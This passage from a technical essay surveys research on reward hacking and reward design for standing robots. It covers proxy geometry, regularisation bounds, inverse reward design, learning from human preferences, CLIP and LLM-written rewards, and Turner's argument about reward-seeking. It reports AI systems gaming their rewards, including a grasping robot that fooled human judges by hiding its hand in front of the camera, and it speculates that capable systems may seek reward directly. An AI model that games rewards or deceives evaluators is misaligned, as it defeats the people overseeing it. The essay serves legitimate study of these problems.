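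In a larger environment, Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and the proxy and the true reward each increase steadily in a fixed direction. They measure the difference between the two rewards by the angle between these directions. If the angle is zero, policies rank in the same order under both rewards. In the example, the angle is about 50 degrees.

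If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees and training starts inside the solid, the true reward rises along the first straight stretch of the path. The path turns each time it meets a face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. This risk grows as training continues, because later stretches point further away from the proxy's direction.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended them to get proxies at different distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments. Random rewards differ from those that people design, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

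In general, the true reward can switch between rising and falling many times as a proxy is maximised. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for some methods that use a proxy to choose among a trained model's answers, the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy's influence grows.

### A rule for stopping early

Since the first stretch is safe, a designer could stop training before the true reward begins to fall. The designer can't see the true reward, but Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy alone is enough if the designer knows an upper limit θ on the angle. Their rule is to stop as soon as

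proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × the proxy's steepest possible rate of gain

Both the distance and the steepest rate are measured within the solid of possible policies. In the triangle, height increases by 1.23 per unit of distance on the first stretch and by 0.14 along the edge. If θ is 50 degrees, the threshold is 0.94, so training stops when it reaches the edge, where the true value is 0.63. A designer could safely continue only if they knew that θ was below about 7 degrees.

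The rule is cautious because it protects against every true reward within the angle θ. If the owner liked jumping, stopping at the edge would give up some true reward. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type of environment. It also does not protect the designer if the real angle is larger than θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with expert judgement, so someone still has to judge the robot's behaviour.

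### Correlation under ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy relative to a reference policy, which represents the ordinary behaviour the designer has in mind. A reward function is a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that this policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

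Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. If the robot can only lie, kneel or stand, height is hackable under the stricter definition. It is safe under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition because the policy that maximises height always stands.

Suppose a robot is rewarded for the height of its head and can kneel on a box 0.8 metres high. The reference policy lies down half the time (head height 0.2 metres), stands 49 per cent of the time (1.6 metres) and kneels on the box 1 per cent of the time (1.8 metres). If standing has a true value of 1 and the other positions have a true value of 0, the correlation between head height and true value under this policy is 0.97. Yet a robot that maximises head height kneels on the box all the time and has an average true value of 0, compared with 0.49 for the reference policy.

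The correlation is high because kneeling on the box is rare before training, so it hardly affects the average. Training then makes the robot kneel on the box every time. Similarly, human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, but the traffic policy described earlier learned to do so.

### Staying near the reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true reward of any policy that visits only situations the reference policy also visits:

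true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ̂ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, and σ and σ̂ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under it. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy's mix of situations differs from the reference policy's. For a robot that always does something the reference policy does with probability p, χ² is 1/p − 1.

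Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this guarantee weak. They calculate the policy's worst result under any true reward with the given correlation to the proxy, and train the policy to make that result as good as possible. The table shows both methods applied to the robot with the box.

| Behaviour | Height (m) | χ² | Minimum value, Laidlaw and colleagues | Minimum value, Liu and colleagues | Actual value |
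|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stands | 1.6 | 1.04 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Always kneels on the box | 1.8 | 99 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0 |

Both methods favour standing, even though the box gives more height. The designer can work out these minimum values without knowing which posture is good, but needs to know the correlation, as well as the mean and spread of the true reward under the reference policy. To estimate these, someone has to judge a sample of the robot's ordinary behaviour.

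In practice, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty based on χ² from the proxy return. They tested this on tasks that Pan and colleagues had used, but for insulin they made the patient's health the true reward and emphasised cost in the proxy, roughly the reverse of the earlier experiment. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, where higher is better.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
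|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| With a penalty for unusual actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| With a penalty for unusual situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

It matters whether the penalty compares actions or the situations they lead to. A slightly weaker push at the ankle is a small change in action, but it could make a balancing robot fall. A penalty on actions alone may not reflect this difference, while a penalty on the resulting situations would, because the robot would be on the floor instead of standing. The penalty for unusual actions failed to improve on the reference policy in two of the three tasks.

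These results are somewhat optimistic because they use the penalty strength that worked best for each method. A designer without access to the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way. Laidlaw and colleagues also make clear that their theorem guarantees an improvement only when the lower limit is above zero.

The penalty also treats rare good behaviour and rare bad behaviour alike. If the reference policy stands only 1 per cent of the time, always standing has a χ² of 99, the same as kneeling on the box. If the reference policy never stands, the theorem doesn't cover a policy that does. Liu and colleagues' method has the same limitation, because the correlation is measured only in situations that the reference policy visits. Staying near a reference policy is therefore useful for improving a robot that already stands fairly often, but much less useful for teaching one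 to stand for the first time.

### How many bits a safe reward needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues consider a far more capable system that knows its environment and finds the best possible policy for its reward. They ask how much information about the designer's preferences the reward must contain to be safe. Their results cover rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them.

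Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two robots. An untrained robot has learned nothing about the world or its designer's wishes, so it is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward over its camera images has extensive information about the world but none about its designer's wishes. It might rearrange its surroundings drastically to produce the images that score highest. The paper focuses on cases where the true value of the superintelligent robot's behaviour is close to zero and that of the untrained robot's is well above it. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V between these two values.

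Their theorem has three main premises:

- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other.
- The designer's preferences are independent of which outcomes the system can bring about.
- The designer fixes the reward before the system learns about its environment.

If the system is to stay above the threshold on average, the reward must then contain at least this many bits of information about the designer's preferences:

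(1/p) × [V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))]

Here ε is the average true value from maximising an arbitrary reward, plus half its standard deviation. The number p describes how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, we take the highest probability with which the system could bring it about and average that over the possible environments. The largest of these averages is p.

With V = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the part in square brackets is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the reward needs at least 4 million bits. Making ε a thousand times smaller raises this only to about 9 million, but making p a thousand times smaller raises it to 4 billion. Attainability matters so much because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the reward has to identify enough good ones that the system can probably reach at least one.

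Four million bits is only half a megabyte, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a safe reward is impractical. Marklund and colleagues conclude that it is by assuming much more extreme values. For an AI agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrations, not measurements. For the part in square brackets to reach terabytes, ε would need trillions of zeros after the decimal point.

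The least realistic premise is that rewards are independent. Someone who likes a robot to stand with its feet 30 centimetres apart will almost certainly accept 31. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes form groups with the same reward and only the groups are independent. The result then depends on how attainable a whole group is. They argue that this may help very little, because similar outcomes may be either all possible or all impossible.

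That seems wrong for the standing robot. It could hardly reproduce one exact sequence of joint angles, but in almost any room it could reach some posture that counts as standing. The attainability of these postures as a group is therefore close to 1, so the theorem sets a minimum of only a few bits. It doesn't prove that a few bits would be enough.

The premise about preferences and possibilities is also doubtful, because designers usually ask for things they think a system can do. The third premise excludes a designer who watches the system and corrects its reward as it learns. Marklund and colleagues regard such continual correction as a promising way to reduce the risk.

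### When limited capability helps

In this model, a system can cause a catastrophe only if it is competent. A system that knows little about its environment can't find the extreme outcomes that score highly under a flawed reward, but it may still find a modest improvement.

Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. They limit capability by penalising the system for moving away from a set of harmless, uninformed policies. They prove that, however few bits of information the designer can convey, some proxy optimised to some degree does better than the best uninformed policy. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others.

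The theorem shows that a suitable combination exists, but not how to find it or how large the improvement would be. A particular proxy might have no safe setting that achieves anything useful. A limit that prevents catastrophe can also prevent the most valuable results, which Marklund and colleagues consider the main drawback of relying on such a limit.

### Weak motors in a bare room

Suppose a robot is in an empty room with a flat floor, and its motors can lift it to its feet but can't make it jump. It can lie, kneel or stand, and these positions have the heights and true values given at the start of this section.

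For this robot, height is a hackable reward in the strict sense but not by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Training could be slow or leave the robot on its knees, but the policy that raises the robot highest is the one the designer wants.

The geometry is equally favourable. If training starts with equal shares of the three postures and follows the steepest path, the true value rises from 0.40 to 0.71 at the edge of the triangle and then to 1. The angle between height and true value is about 24 degrees. A designer who knew this angle could apply the stopping rule and still train the robot until it always stood. A designer who assumed 30 degrees to be safe would stop at a true value of 0.71, where the robot kneels in more than a third of its episodes.

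The result about omitted attributes applies to motor wear, which the reward leaves out. If the robot can rise on tiptoe, a reward for height encourages it to do so for a few extra centimetres, however much this strains its motors. Whether that makes the robot worse than one that never stood up depends on how much its owner cares about motor wear. Marklund and colleagues' bound has little relevance here because the robot is too weak to cause a catastrophe.

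The theorem about simulators applies regardless of what is in the room. If the simulated motors are stronger than the real ones, training may favour a way of getting up that the physical robot can't complete.

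## Replacing the measurement with a judgement

Head height is an adequate reward for a robot with weak motors in a bare room, but only if the designer knows the room will stay bare. Researchers have tried four ways to rely less on a measurement chosen in advance. They treat the written reward as evidence of the intended goal, ask people to compare behaviours, score pictures of the robot by how well they match a sentence describing the goal, or have a language model write and revise the reward code. Each method still trains the robot on a number that is a proxy for the goal.

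### The written reward as a clue

A designer who rewards head height usually has a particular kind of room in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, use that fact to work backwards from the written reward r̂ to the true reward r\*. They assume that a designer is more likely to write r̂ if training on it produces good behaviour in the training environment:

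P(r̂ | r\*) ∝ exp(β × J\*(r̂))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and J\*(r̂) is the true return that a robot trained on r̂ would earn in the training environment. The number β describes the designer's skill. At β = 0 the designer picks a reward at random, and at a high β they nearly always pick one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(r\* | r̂) ∝ P(r\*) × exp(β × J\*(r̂)) / Z(r\*)

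P(r\*) is how plausible r\* was beforehand. Z(r\*) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written.

Suppose the designer of the standing robot might have wanted any of four things:

- **A:** a head high above the floor of the room;
- **B:** a head high above whatever surface the robot is on;
- **C:** the same as A, but with 1 subtracted whenever the robot is on anything other than the floor;
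- **D:** a head close to the floor.

The designer could have rewarded a high head, which makes the robot stand with its head at 1.4 metres, or a low head, which makes it lie with its head at 0.2 metres. With β = 5 and J\* measured per step, the probability of rewarding a high head is 99.75 per cent for a designer who wanted A, B or C and 0.25 per cent for one who wanted D. If all four goals were equally plausible beforehand, then after the designer rewards a high head, A, B and C have a probability of 33.3 per cent each and D has 0.08 per cent.

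The designer's code rewards exactly A, but A is no more likely than B or C to be what the designer wanted. All three lead to the same behaviour in a bare room, so the code is not evidence for one over the others.

Now the robot moves to a house with a table 0.8 metres high and a staircase whose first step is 0.2 metres high.

| Behaviour | A | B | C | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
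| Stands on the floor | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Kneels on the table | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Stands on the table | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Stands on the first stair | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The robot climbs onto the table if it maximises the written reward. It does the same if it maximises the average of the three candidate rewards, because averaging turns them back into a single reward and discards the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a sample of likely rewards and choose the behaviour with the highest worst-case reward across the sample, which here is standing on the floor.

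Worst-case planning has to ignore very unlikely candidates. If the sample included D, the robot would lie down, because lying never scores below −0.2, while standing scores −1.4 under D. The result also depends on where each reward has its zero. Subtracting 1 from every score under B wouldn't change how B ranks the behaviours, but standing on the table would then tie with standing on the floor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got their best results by adjusting the candidates so that they all gave the same score to typical behaviour from training.

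They tested the method on grid maps where a robot had to reach a target, preferably over dirt instead of grass. The test maps also contained lava, which the designer had forgotten. The robot largely avoided the lava, even when it had no lava detector and worked from raw sensor readings. It did worse when a program first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The method then had to use rewards calculated from the raw readings to explain behaviour planned from those labels, which made the inference harder.

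### What the inference takes for granted

The staircase in the example shows a drawback of this caution. The owner may want the robot to go upstairs, but it avoids the stairs for the same reason it avoids the table. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava, and suggest that it ask the designer. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a related rule, which prefers actions whose reward varies little between the candidates. That rule would also keep the robot off the stairs.

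The proxy is now the list of candidate rewards, together with the record of what the designer had in mind. If the list contained only A and D, the robot would be almost certain of A and would climb onto the table. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the candidates don't have to be rewards the designer could have written. The list can therefore include B even if the designer couldn't measure the table's height, but someone still has to think of including a reward that takes surfaces into account.

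The record can mislead too. Suppose the training room had a table and the designer never noticed the robot climbing on it. The method would assume that the designer knew about the table when choosing the written reward, and so would treat that reward as evidence that climbing was welcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list systematic mistakes by the designer as a problem for future work.

### Choosing the better clip

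People can judge standing more easily than they can define it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a training method based on this ability. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls it a tie or answers that they can't tell. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the robot trains on the reward model's output. These steps run at the same time, so people keep comparing new clips as the robot improves.

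Let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards that the model gives to the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Chess ratings work on the same principle, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. If a clip of steady standing totals 3 and a clip of swaying totals 2, the model predicts that people will choose steady standing 73 per cent of the time.

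Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which adds up

−ln P(the clip that the person chose)

over all the comparisons. If the person does choose steady standing, this comparison adds 0.31 to the loss. If they choose swaying, it adds 1.31, and the adjustment raises the reward for whatever the swaying clip contains. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip. Christiano and colleagues also assume that one answer in ten is random, because people sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the choice is.

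The pairs of clips shown were those on which three trained reward models disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

### Nine hundred comparisons for a backflip

The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Christiano and colleagues taught it to flip backwards, land upright and repeat, using 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. Meanwhile, the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

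For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. Their formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that increases with height, backward speed, and the effort of the joints in the direction they are moving. The robot learned to flip, but OpenAI describes the result as much less elegant. The test covered only one movement, and the same people designed and judged it, so it doesn't show that comparisons are generally faster than code.

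A broader test used eight standard simulated robots and hid their usual reward functions from the learner. With 700 human comparisons for each task, the method did almost as well as training on the usual reward. With 1,400 comparisons generated by a program that always preferred the clip with the higher usual reward, it did slightly better than training on the usual reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gives better guidance because it also rewards behaviour that typically comes before success. This can speed up learning, but it can also mean that a robot is rewarded for the earlier behaviour without reaching the goal.

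### What the viewer can't see

The proxy in this method is what a person notices in a short clip. The standard reward functions for these robots include a penalty for large torques, and Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because viewers can't see torque. A standing robot could strain its motors in every clip and still win every comparison, as long as it looked steady. A two-second clip also shows little about whether the robot would still be standing after a minute.

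Training on human judgements can reward behaviour that only looks right to the viewer. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the person judging the clip. The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

A standing robot could do something similar if the camera were directly in front of it. If it leaned back slightly against a wall, the viewer might not see that the wall was holding it up. A second camera at the side would help. The designer has to choose camera positions as carefully as they would have chosen a measurement.

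The instructions given to viewers can also reintroduce a measurement. For the four-legged robot Ant, Christiano and colleagues told people to prefer the robot that was standing upright and, if neither was, the one whose centre was higher. People who follow this rule are applying a height reward by eye. The rule worked well, and Ant learned better from human comparisons than from the program's. But if the scene had contained a box, people following the same rule would have preferred a robot that had collapsed on the box to one that had collapsed on the floor.

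A reward model is also reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have judged. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the trained programs sometimes behaved bizarrely. In the video game Pong, for example, one learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies. Similarly, if people have never compared a clip of a robot kneeling on a box, the reward for kneeling there depends on how the network happens to generalise.

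### Matching a picture to a sentence

Vision-language models, which process both images and text, can take over the viewer's job. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used one called CLIP. It consists of two neural networks, which turn an image and a piece of text into two lists of numbers, or vectors. Because CLIP learned from captioned images, the vectors for an image and a fitting caption point in similar directions. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

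reward = (image vector · text vector) / (length of image vector × length of text vector)

To teach a simulated humanoid to kneel, the researchers supplied only the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling". They tried eight postures.

| Posture | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| Standing up | 100% |
| Kneeling | 100% |
| Lotus position | 100% |
| Splits | 100% |
| Arms raised | 100% |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
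| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

One of the researchers judged the episodes by eye and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the posture for at least half of it. A robot that stood for 60 per cent of the episode and then fell over would have passed. The humanoid failed to stand on one leg, which may be physically impossible for it because its feet are round. Rocamonde and colleagues think it failed to cross its arms or put its hands on its hips because those postures look very similar to ordinary standing and CLIP couldn't distinguish them.

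For kneeling, the researchers compared four versions of CLIP. The robot succeeded in every episode with the largest version and never succeeded with the three smaller ones. This jump is surprising because the reward's agreement with human labels on a set of images improved smoothly with size. A designer could therefore find that a reward model agrees quite well with people and still not know whether a robot can learn from it.

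The appearance of the scene also affected the result. In the simulator's original colours, the robot knelt successfully in 36 per cent of episodes. More realistic colours for the robot and background raised this to 91 per cent, and a better camera position raised it further, to 100 per cent. Neither change altered the robot's body or the floor it knelt on, but both affected the proxy, which is the resemblance between an image and a sentence and so depends on everything in the picture.

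It also depends on what the sentence leaves out. Neither the sentence about kneeling nor the height formula mentions strained motors. Rocamonde and colleagues expect larger models to fix the failures they saw, but not this kind of omission, and they call independent monitoring of the trained robots crucial.

### Newer judges

A single image can't show whether a robot is standing or at the top of a jump. *MVR* (2026) uses a model that compares text with video, and combines several camera views, which should make both jumping and hidden supports easier to detect. It uses Rocamonde and colleagues' method as a baseline, but with the second-largest version of CLIP, to match the size of its own video model. Rocamonde and colleagues' robot never learned to kneel with that version, so the comparison may make the older method look weaker than it is.

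*Reward-Zero* (2026) compared CLIP with captioning models, which describe a scene in words, by testing whether each could recognise progress between two moments of a task. CLIP was right in 13 of 18 cases and the best captioning methods in 12, which is too small a difference to matter. Captioning was much slower, taking about 2 seconds per image compared with about 5 milliseconds for CLIP. Scoring 10 million steps one after another would take 14 hours with CLIP and 231 days with captioning.

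Researchers have also begun to build models for judging robots. *RoboReward* (2026) presents general-purpose ones. By July 2026, there was enough work on models that estimate a robot's progress for a survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026). Using the estimated progress directly as a reward can again give the robot an incentive to sit.

### Language models that write the code

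Language models can also write the reward function as ordinary code, which runs fast enough for thousands of simulated robots. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the cycle of training, checking and editing that human designers usually follow by hand:

1. GPT-4 reads the simulator's code and a short description of the task, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. A separate policy trains on each one.
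3. A fixed measure of success, which the benchmark supplies, scores the policies.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function with a summary of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

Each run repeats the cycle five times, and the researchers did five runs for each task, which gives a total of up to 400 reward functions per task.

They tested Eureka on 29 tasks with 10 kinds of robot, comparing its reward functions with ones that experts had written for the same benchmarks. They report that Eureka outperformed the experts on 83 per cent of tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent on a normalised scale. The 83 per cent appears to include ties, because it matches the 24 of 29 tasks on which the detailed results describe scores equal to or better than the experts' (all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other).

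The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human-written rewards, which favoured the experts. But Eureka could choose among its many attempts using the same measure that was later used to compare it with the experts. Most of its reward functions correlated only weakly with the human ones, and a few correlated negatively but worked much better.

The proxy in Eureka is the measure of success, because the search tries to improve it. If the measure were head height at the end of the episode, Eureka would look for the reward function that gets a robot's head highest, and kneeling on a table would count as progress however good the code was. Ma and colleagues recognise that the measure may not match what people want. In one experiment, they replaced the automatic summaries with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. The resulting robot ran slightly slower, but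 a large majority of 20 people preferred its movement.

### Watching the robot before revising

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) also automates the written comments. Its system, RDA, uses GPT-5 to divide an instruction into subtasks and write several reward functions. After a policy has trained on each function, GPT-5 looks at images from three episodes per policy, scores every subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1, and describes what went wrong. It then revises the subtasks and the reward functions.

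GPT-5's prompt includes an instruction to look for unintended methods, with crawling as an example. In a sample report, a humanoid starts walking towards a package but drops into a crawl. The report scores this 0.5 and changes the subtask from "move to package" to "walk upright toward the package".

In the experiments, a humanoid that was supposed to push a package with both hands leaned its torso against the package instead. The package reached the target, so this would have counted as a success under Eureka's kind of feedback. GPT-5 reported the leaning and rewrote the code so that the reward for moving the package was multiplied by a score for hand contact. That score depended on the hand with the worse contact, so using one hand wasn't enough.

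Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka, both running on GPT-5, and with the benchmarks' own detailed rewards. Success means the object ended up where it should. Alignment is a rating of how well videos of the robot match the instruction.

| Tasks | Reward design | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Human-written | 0.68 | 0.74 |
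| 4 humanoid tasks | RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Eureka | 0.47 | Slightly higher than RDA |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Human-written | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Visual analysis of the robot seems to help most. On two of the tasks, adding it to an improved version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. Dividing the task into subtasks then raised alignment by only 0.02, but it also raised success from 0.83 to 1. The search takes a lot of computation, with each humanoid task needing 240 to 360 hours of processor time on an advanced AI chip.

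GPT-4.1, not a person, rated the videos for alignment. The researchers chose it over GPT-5 to reduce bias, but both models come from OpenAI, so they may still overlook the same faults. The scale is also unclear. According to the paper, the ratings run from 1 to 5 and the researchers divided them by 5, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible score, yet the human-written reward for the package task has a score of 0.08.

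The comparison with human-written rewards may also be unfair because Lee and colleagues wrote their own instructions for the humanoid benchmark, which has none. If the benchmark's designers only wanted the package to arrive, leaving the robot's hands out of the reward was not a mistake.

In RDA, the proxy is GPT-5's judgement, which is only partly visual. GPT-5 is also instructed to support its scores with the values of the reward terms, which come from the code under review. If a term called "upright" measured the wrong thing, a high value could lead GPT-5 to score a poor posture as a success.

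### Reading the reward

RDA's reward functions are still code, and reading them can reveal faults. One that Lee and colleagues print in full, for the package task, has a term for standing upright:

0.15 × exp(−((pelvis height − 1.65) / 0.2)²)

In *HumanoidBench* (2024), which supplies the task, 1.65 metres is the height of the robot's *head* when it stands. The robot is a Unitree H1, which is about 1.7 metres tall according to *SkillBlender* (2025), so its pelvis must be well below 1.65 metres when it stands on the floor. If the pelvis is 1 metre high when the robot stands, the term is practically zero whether the robot stands or crouches. The package is a cube 0.8 metres high, and a robot standing on top of it would receive 57 per cent of the maximum, so GPT-5's reward for standing favoured climbing onto the package.

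The same code has a second fault. It gives a bonus of 8 when the package comes within 0.1 metres of the target, and the episode then ends. A robot that stops just short of the target can keep collecting the other reward terms, perhaps 0.5 per step. With the discount factor of 0.98 used in training, this adds up to about 25 if several hundred steps remain, so the robot gets more reward by never finishing. In Lee and colleagues' printed example, the robot crouches throughout and the package stops close to the target without reaching it. Both behaviours fit the two faults, but the names of the terms in that analysis don't match the printed code, so the robot may have trained on a different version.

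GPT-5's revision dealt with the hands and mentioned neither fault. Anyone who knows the robot's height can find the first fault by reading one line. Nobody could find a fault that way in Christiano and colleagues' reward model for the backflip, because it has over 4,000 weights and none of them stands for "height" or "upright". CLIP is far larger, and reading its weights wouldn't have revealed that the colour of the background mattered.

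Designers can still test a reward they can't read. Knox and colleagues' check, which compares the returns of a good and a bad behaviour, works for any reward function. A designer could run CLIP on pictures of the robot standing, kneeling on a box and leaning on a wall, and see which scores highest. But this covers only the cases the designer thinks of. A reader of the Control Suite's four-term formula can see that no term concerns the feet, and so can work out which cases to try.

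How much this loss matters depends on what the designer wants. For a backflip, or a natural way of pushing a package, written measurements did poorly and judgement brought the robot closer to what people meant. For plain standing, the rule based on the feet, torso and head matches a person's judgement in nearly every posture considered so far, and anyone can check it. A learned judge would add most for qualities that rule doesn't measure, such as whether the robot gets up in a way that would alarm a bystander.

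RDA suggests a way to have some of both, because the robot trains on code and the judge only helps to choose and revise that code. This may also make the judge harder to exploit. When the robot trains directly on CLIP's score, every update to the policy favours whatever the score overrates. In RDA, the judge chooses among at most 40 reward functions for a humanoid task, so any posture it wrongly approves must come from training on code that people can read.

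## Whether the trained robot pursues height, standing or neither

Rewarding a robot for head height determines which behaviour training strengthens, but it doesn't establish that the trained robot is trying to raise its head. The finished policy is a network that turns observations into motor commands. On a bare, flat floor, a policy that keeps the head high, one that balances on the feet and one that straightens the legs could all produce the same upright posture, but they can behave differently outside the training room.

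### Reward as reinforcement

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that trained systems will not generally aim for reward, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those computations need not concern reward.

In the four-step example at the start, the attempt that ended on two feet had an above-average return of 3.2, so training made its actions slightly more probable. This update changed how the network responds to joint angles and tilt, but it didn't add the number 3.2 or a measurement of head height to the network. It would strengthen whatever the network already used to choose its movements, whether that was an estimate of head height or only the angle of the knees.

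A standing policy may have no way to represent the quantity its reward measures. The HoST policy, for instance, receives no height reading. A network could use the robot's tilt and joint positions to calculate how far the head is above the feet, but it couldn't determine whether the feet were on the floor or on a box, so it couldn't aim for height above the floor.

A robot that pursues neither height nor standing could still learn to climb. If a box were in the same place in every episode, the movements for climbing it would earn more reward, so training would strengthen them. A robot can therefore hack its reward without aiming for reward, or even for height.

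Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Suppose the robot can either press a switch that sets its reward to 10 in any posture, or stand up while the reward is turned off. A reward optimizer presses the switch and may never get up. A robot that aims for height or for standing gets up, because pressing the switch doesn't make it higher or help it stand.

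### Selection for reward

Turner argues that policies selected for high reward need not want reward, just as evolution selected humans for passing on their genes without making that their main aim. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that accompanies it during training. On a flat floor, a high head, straight legs and weight on the feet occur together, so training favours all of them equally.

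Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learning algorithm will reach the best policy for its reward. Turner replies that real systems don't meet the theorems' conditions, which require far more exploration than is practical. A machine that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. A robot that has never pressed the reward switch has had no experience that would make it more likely to do so.

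Turner also argues that an intelligent system with some other aim would avoid pressing the switch. If it cared about standing, it could predict that pressing the switch would train it to press again, and that it would then stop standing. A standing policy doesn't understand its own training, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

### When reward could become an aim

In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy without learning to predict the consequences of its actions. The humanoid in *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, by contrast, simulates possible movements and scores them with the reward formula before it acts, so it does search for high reward. If its simulation included a box, it could find a way onto the box without having trained on climbing.

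Even this planner searches for high values of a height formula. It would press the reward switch only if its simulation included the switch and the effect of pressing it. More capable planners might model their own training this way, which is one reason to expect some of them to seek reward directly.

Language models may also learn to seek reward because they read about rewards and reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins. Training can then strengthen reward-related reasoning that may already be present. Turner's essay did not analyse this case, and he has since said that it makes reward-seeking more likely than he thought in 2022. The essay does mention that varied training could have a similar effect. If a system is trained to solve mazes and write sonnets, thinking about reward may help with both tasks, while a skill specific to mazes helps with only one.

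Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that fewer people had made the mistake than Turner supposed, and that the usual worries about reward functions didn't depend on it. Turner's later essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* quotes an earlier passage in which Ngo said the objective function is a designer's most powerful tool because it *shapes* a system's motivations, not because it *defines* them.

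Ngo argued that improving the reward is still worthwhile, especially as designers have few other ways to influence what a system learns. Turner answered that he had little idea which changes to a reward would produce better motivations. Ngo's point seems right for the standing robot, because a reward that requires weight on the feet stops training from strengthening the movements for kneeling on a box, whatever the robot's aim is.

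### A coin at the end of the level

A system can also learn the wrong aim from a correct reward. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a trained system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Reaching the coin ends the episode and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The researchers trained a network with PPO on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million steps. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

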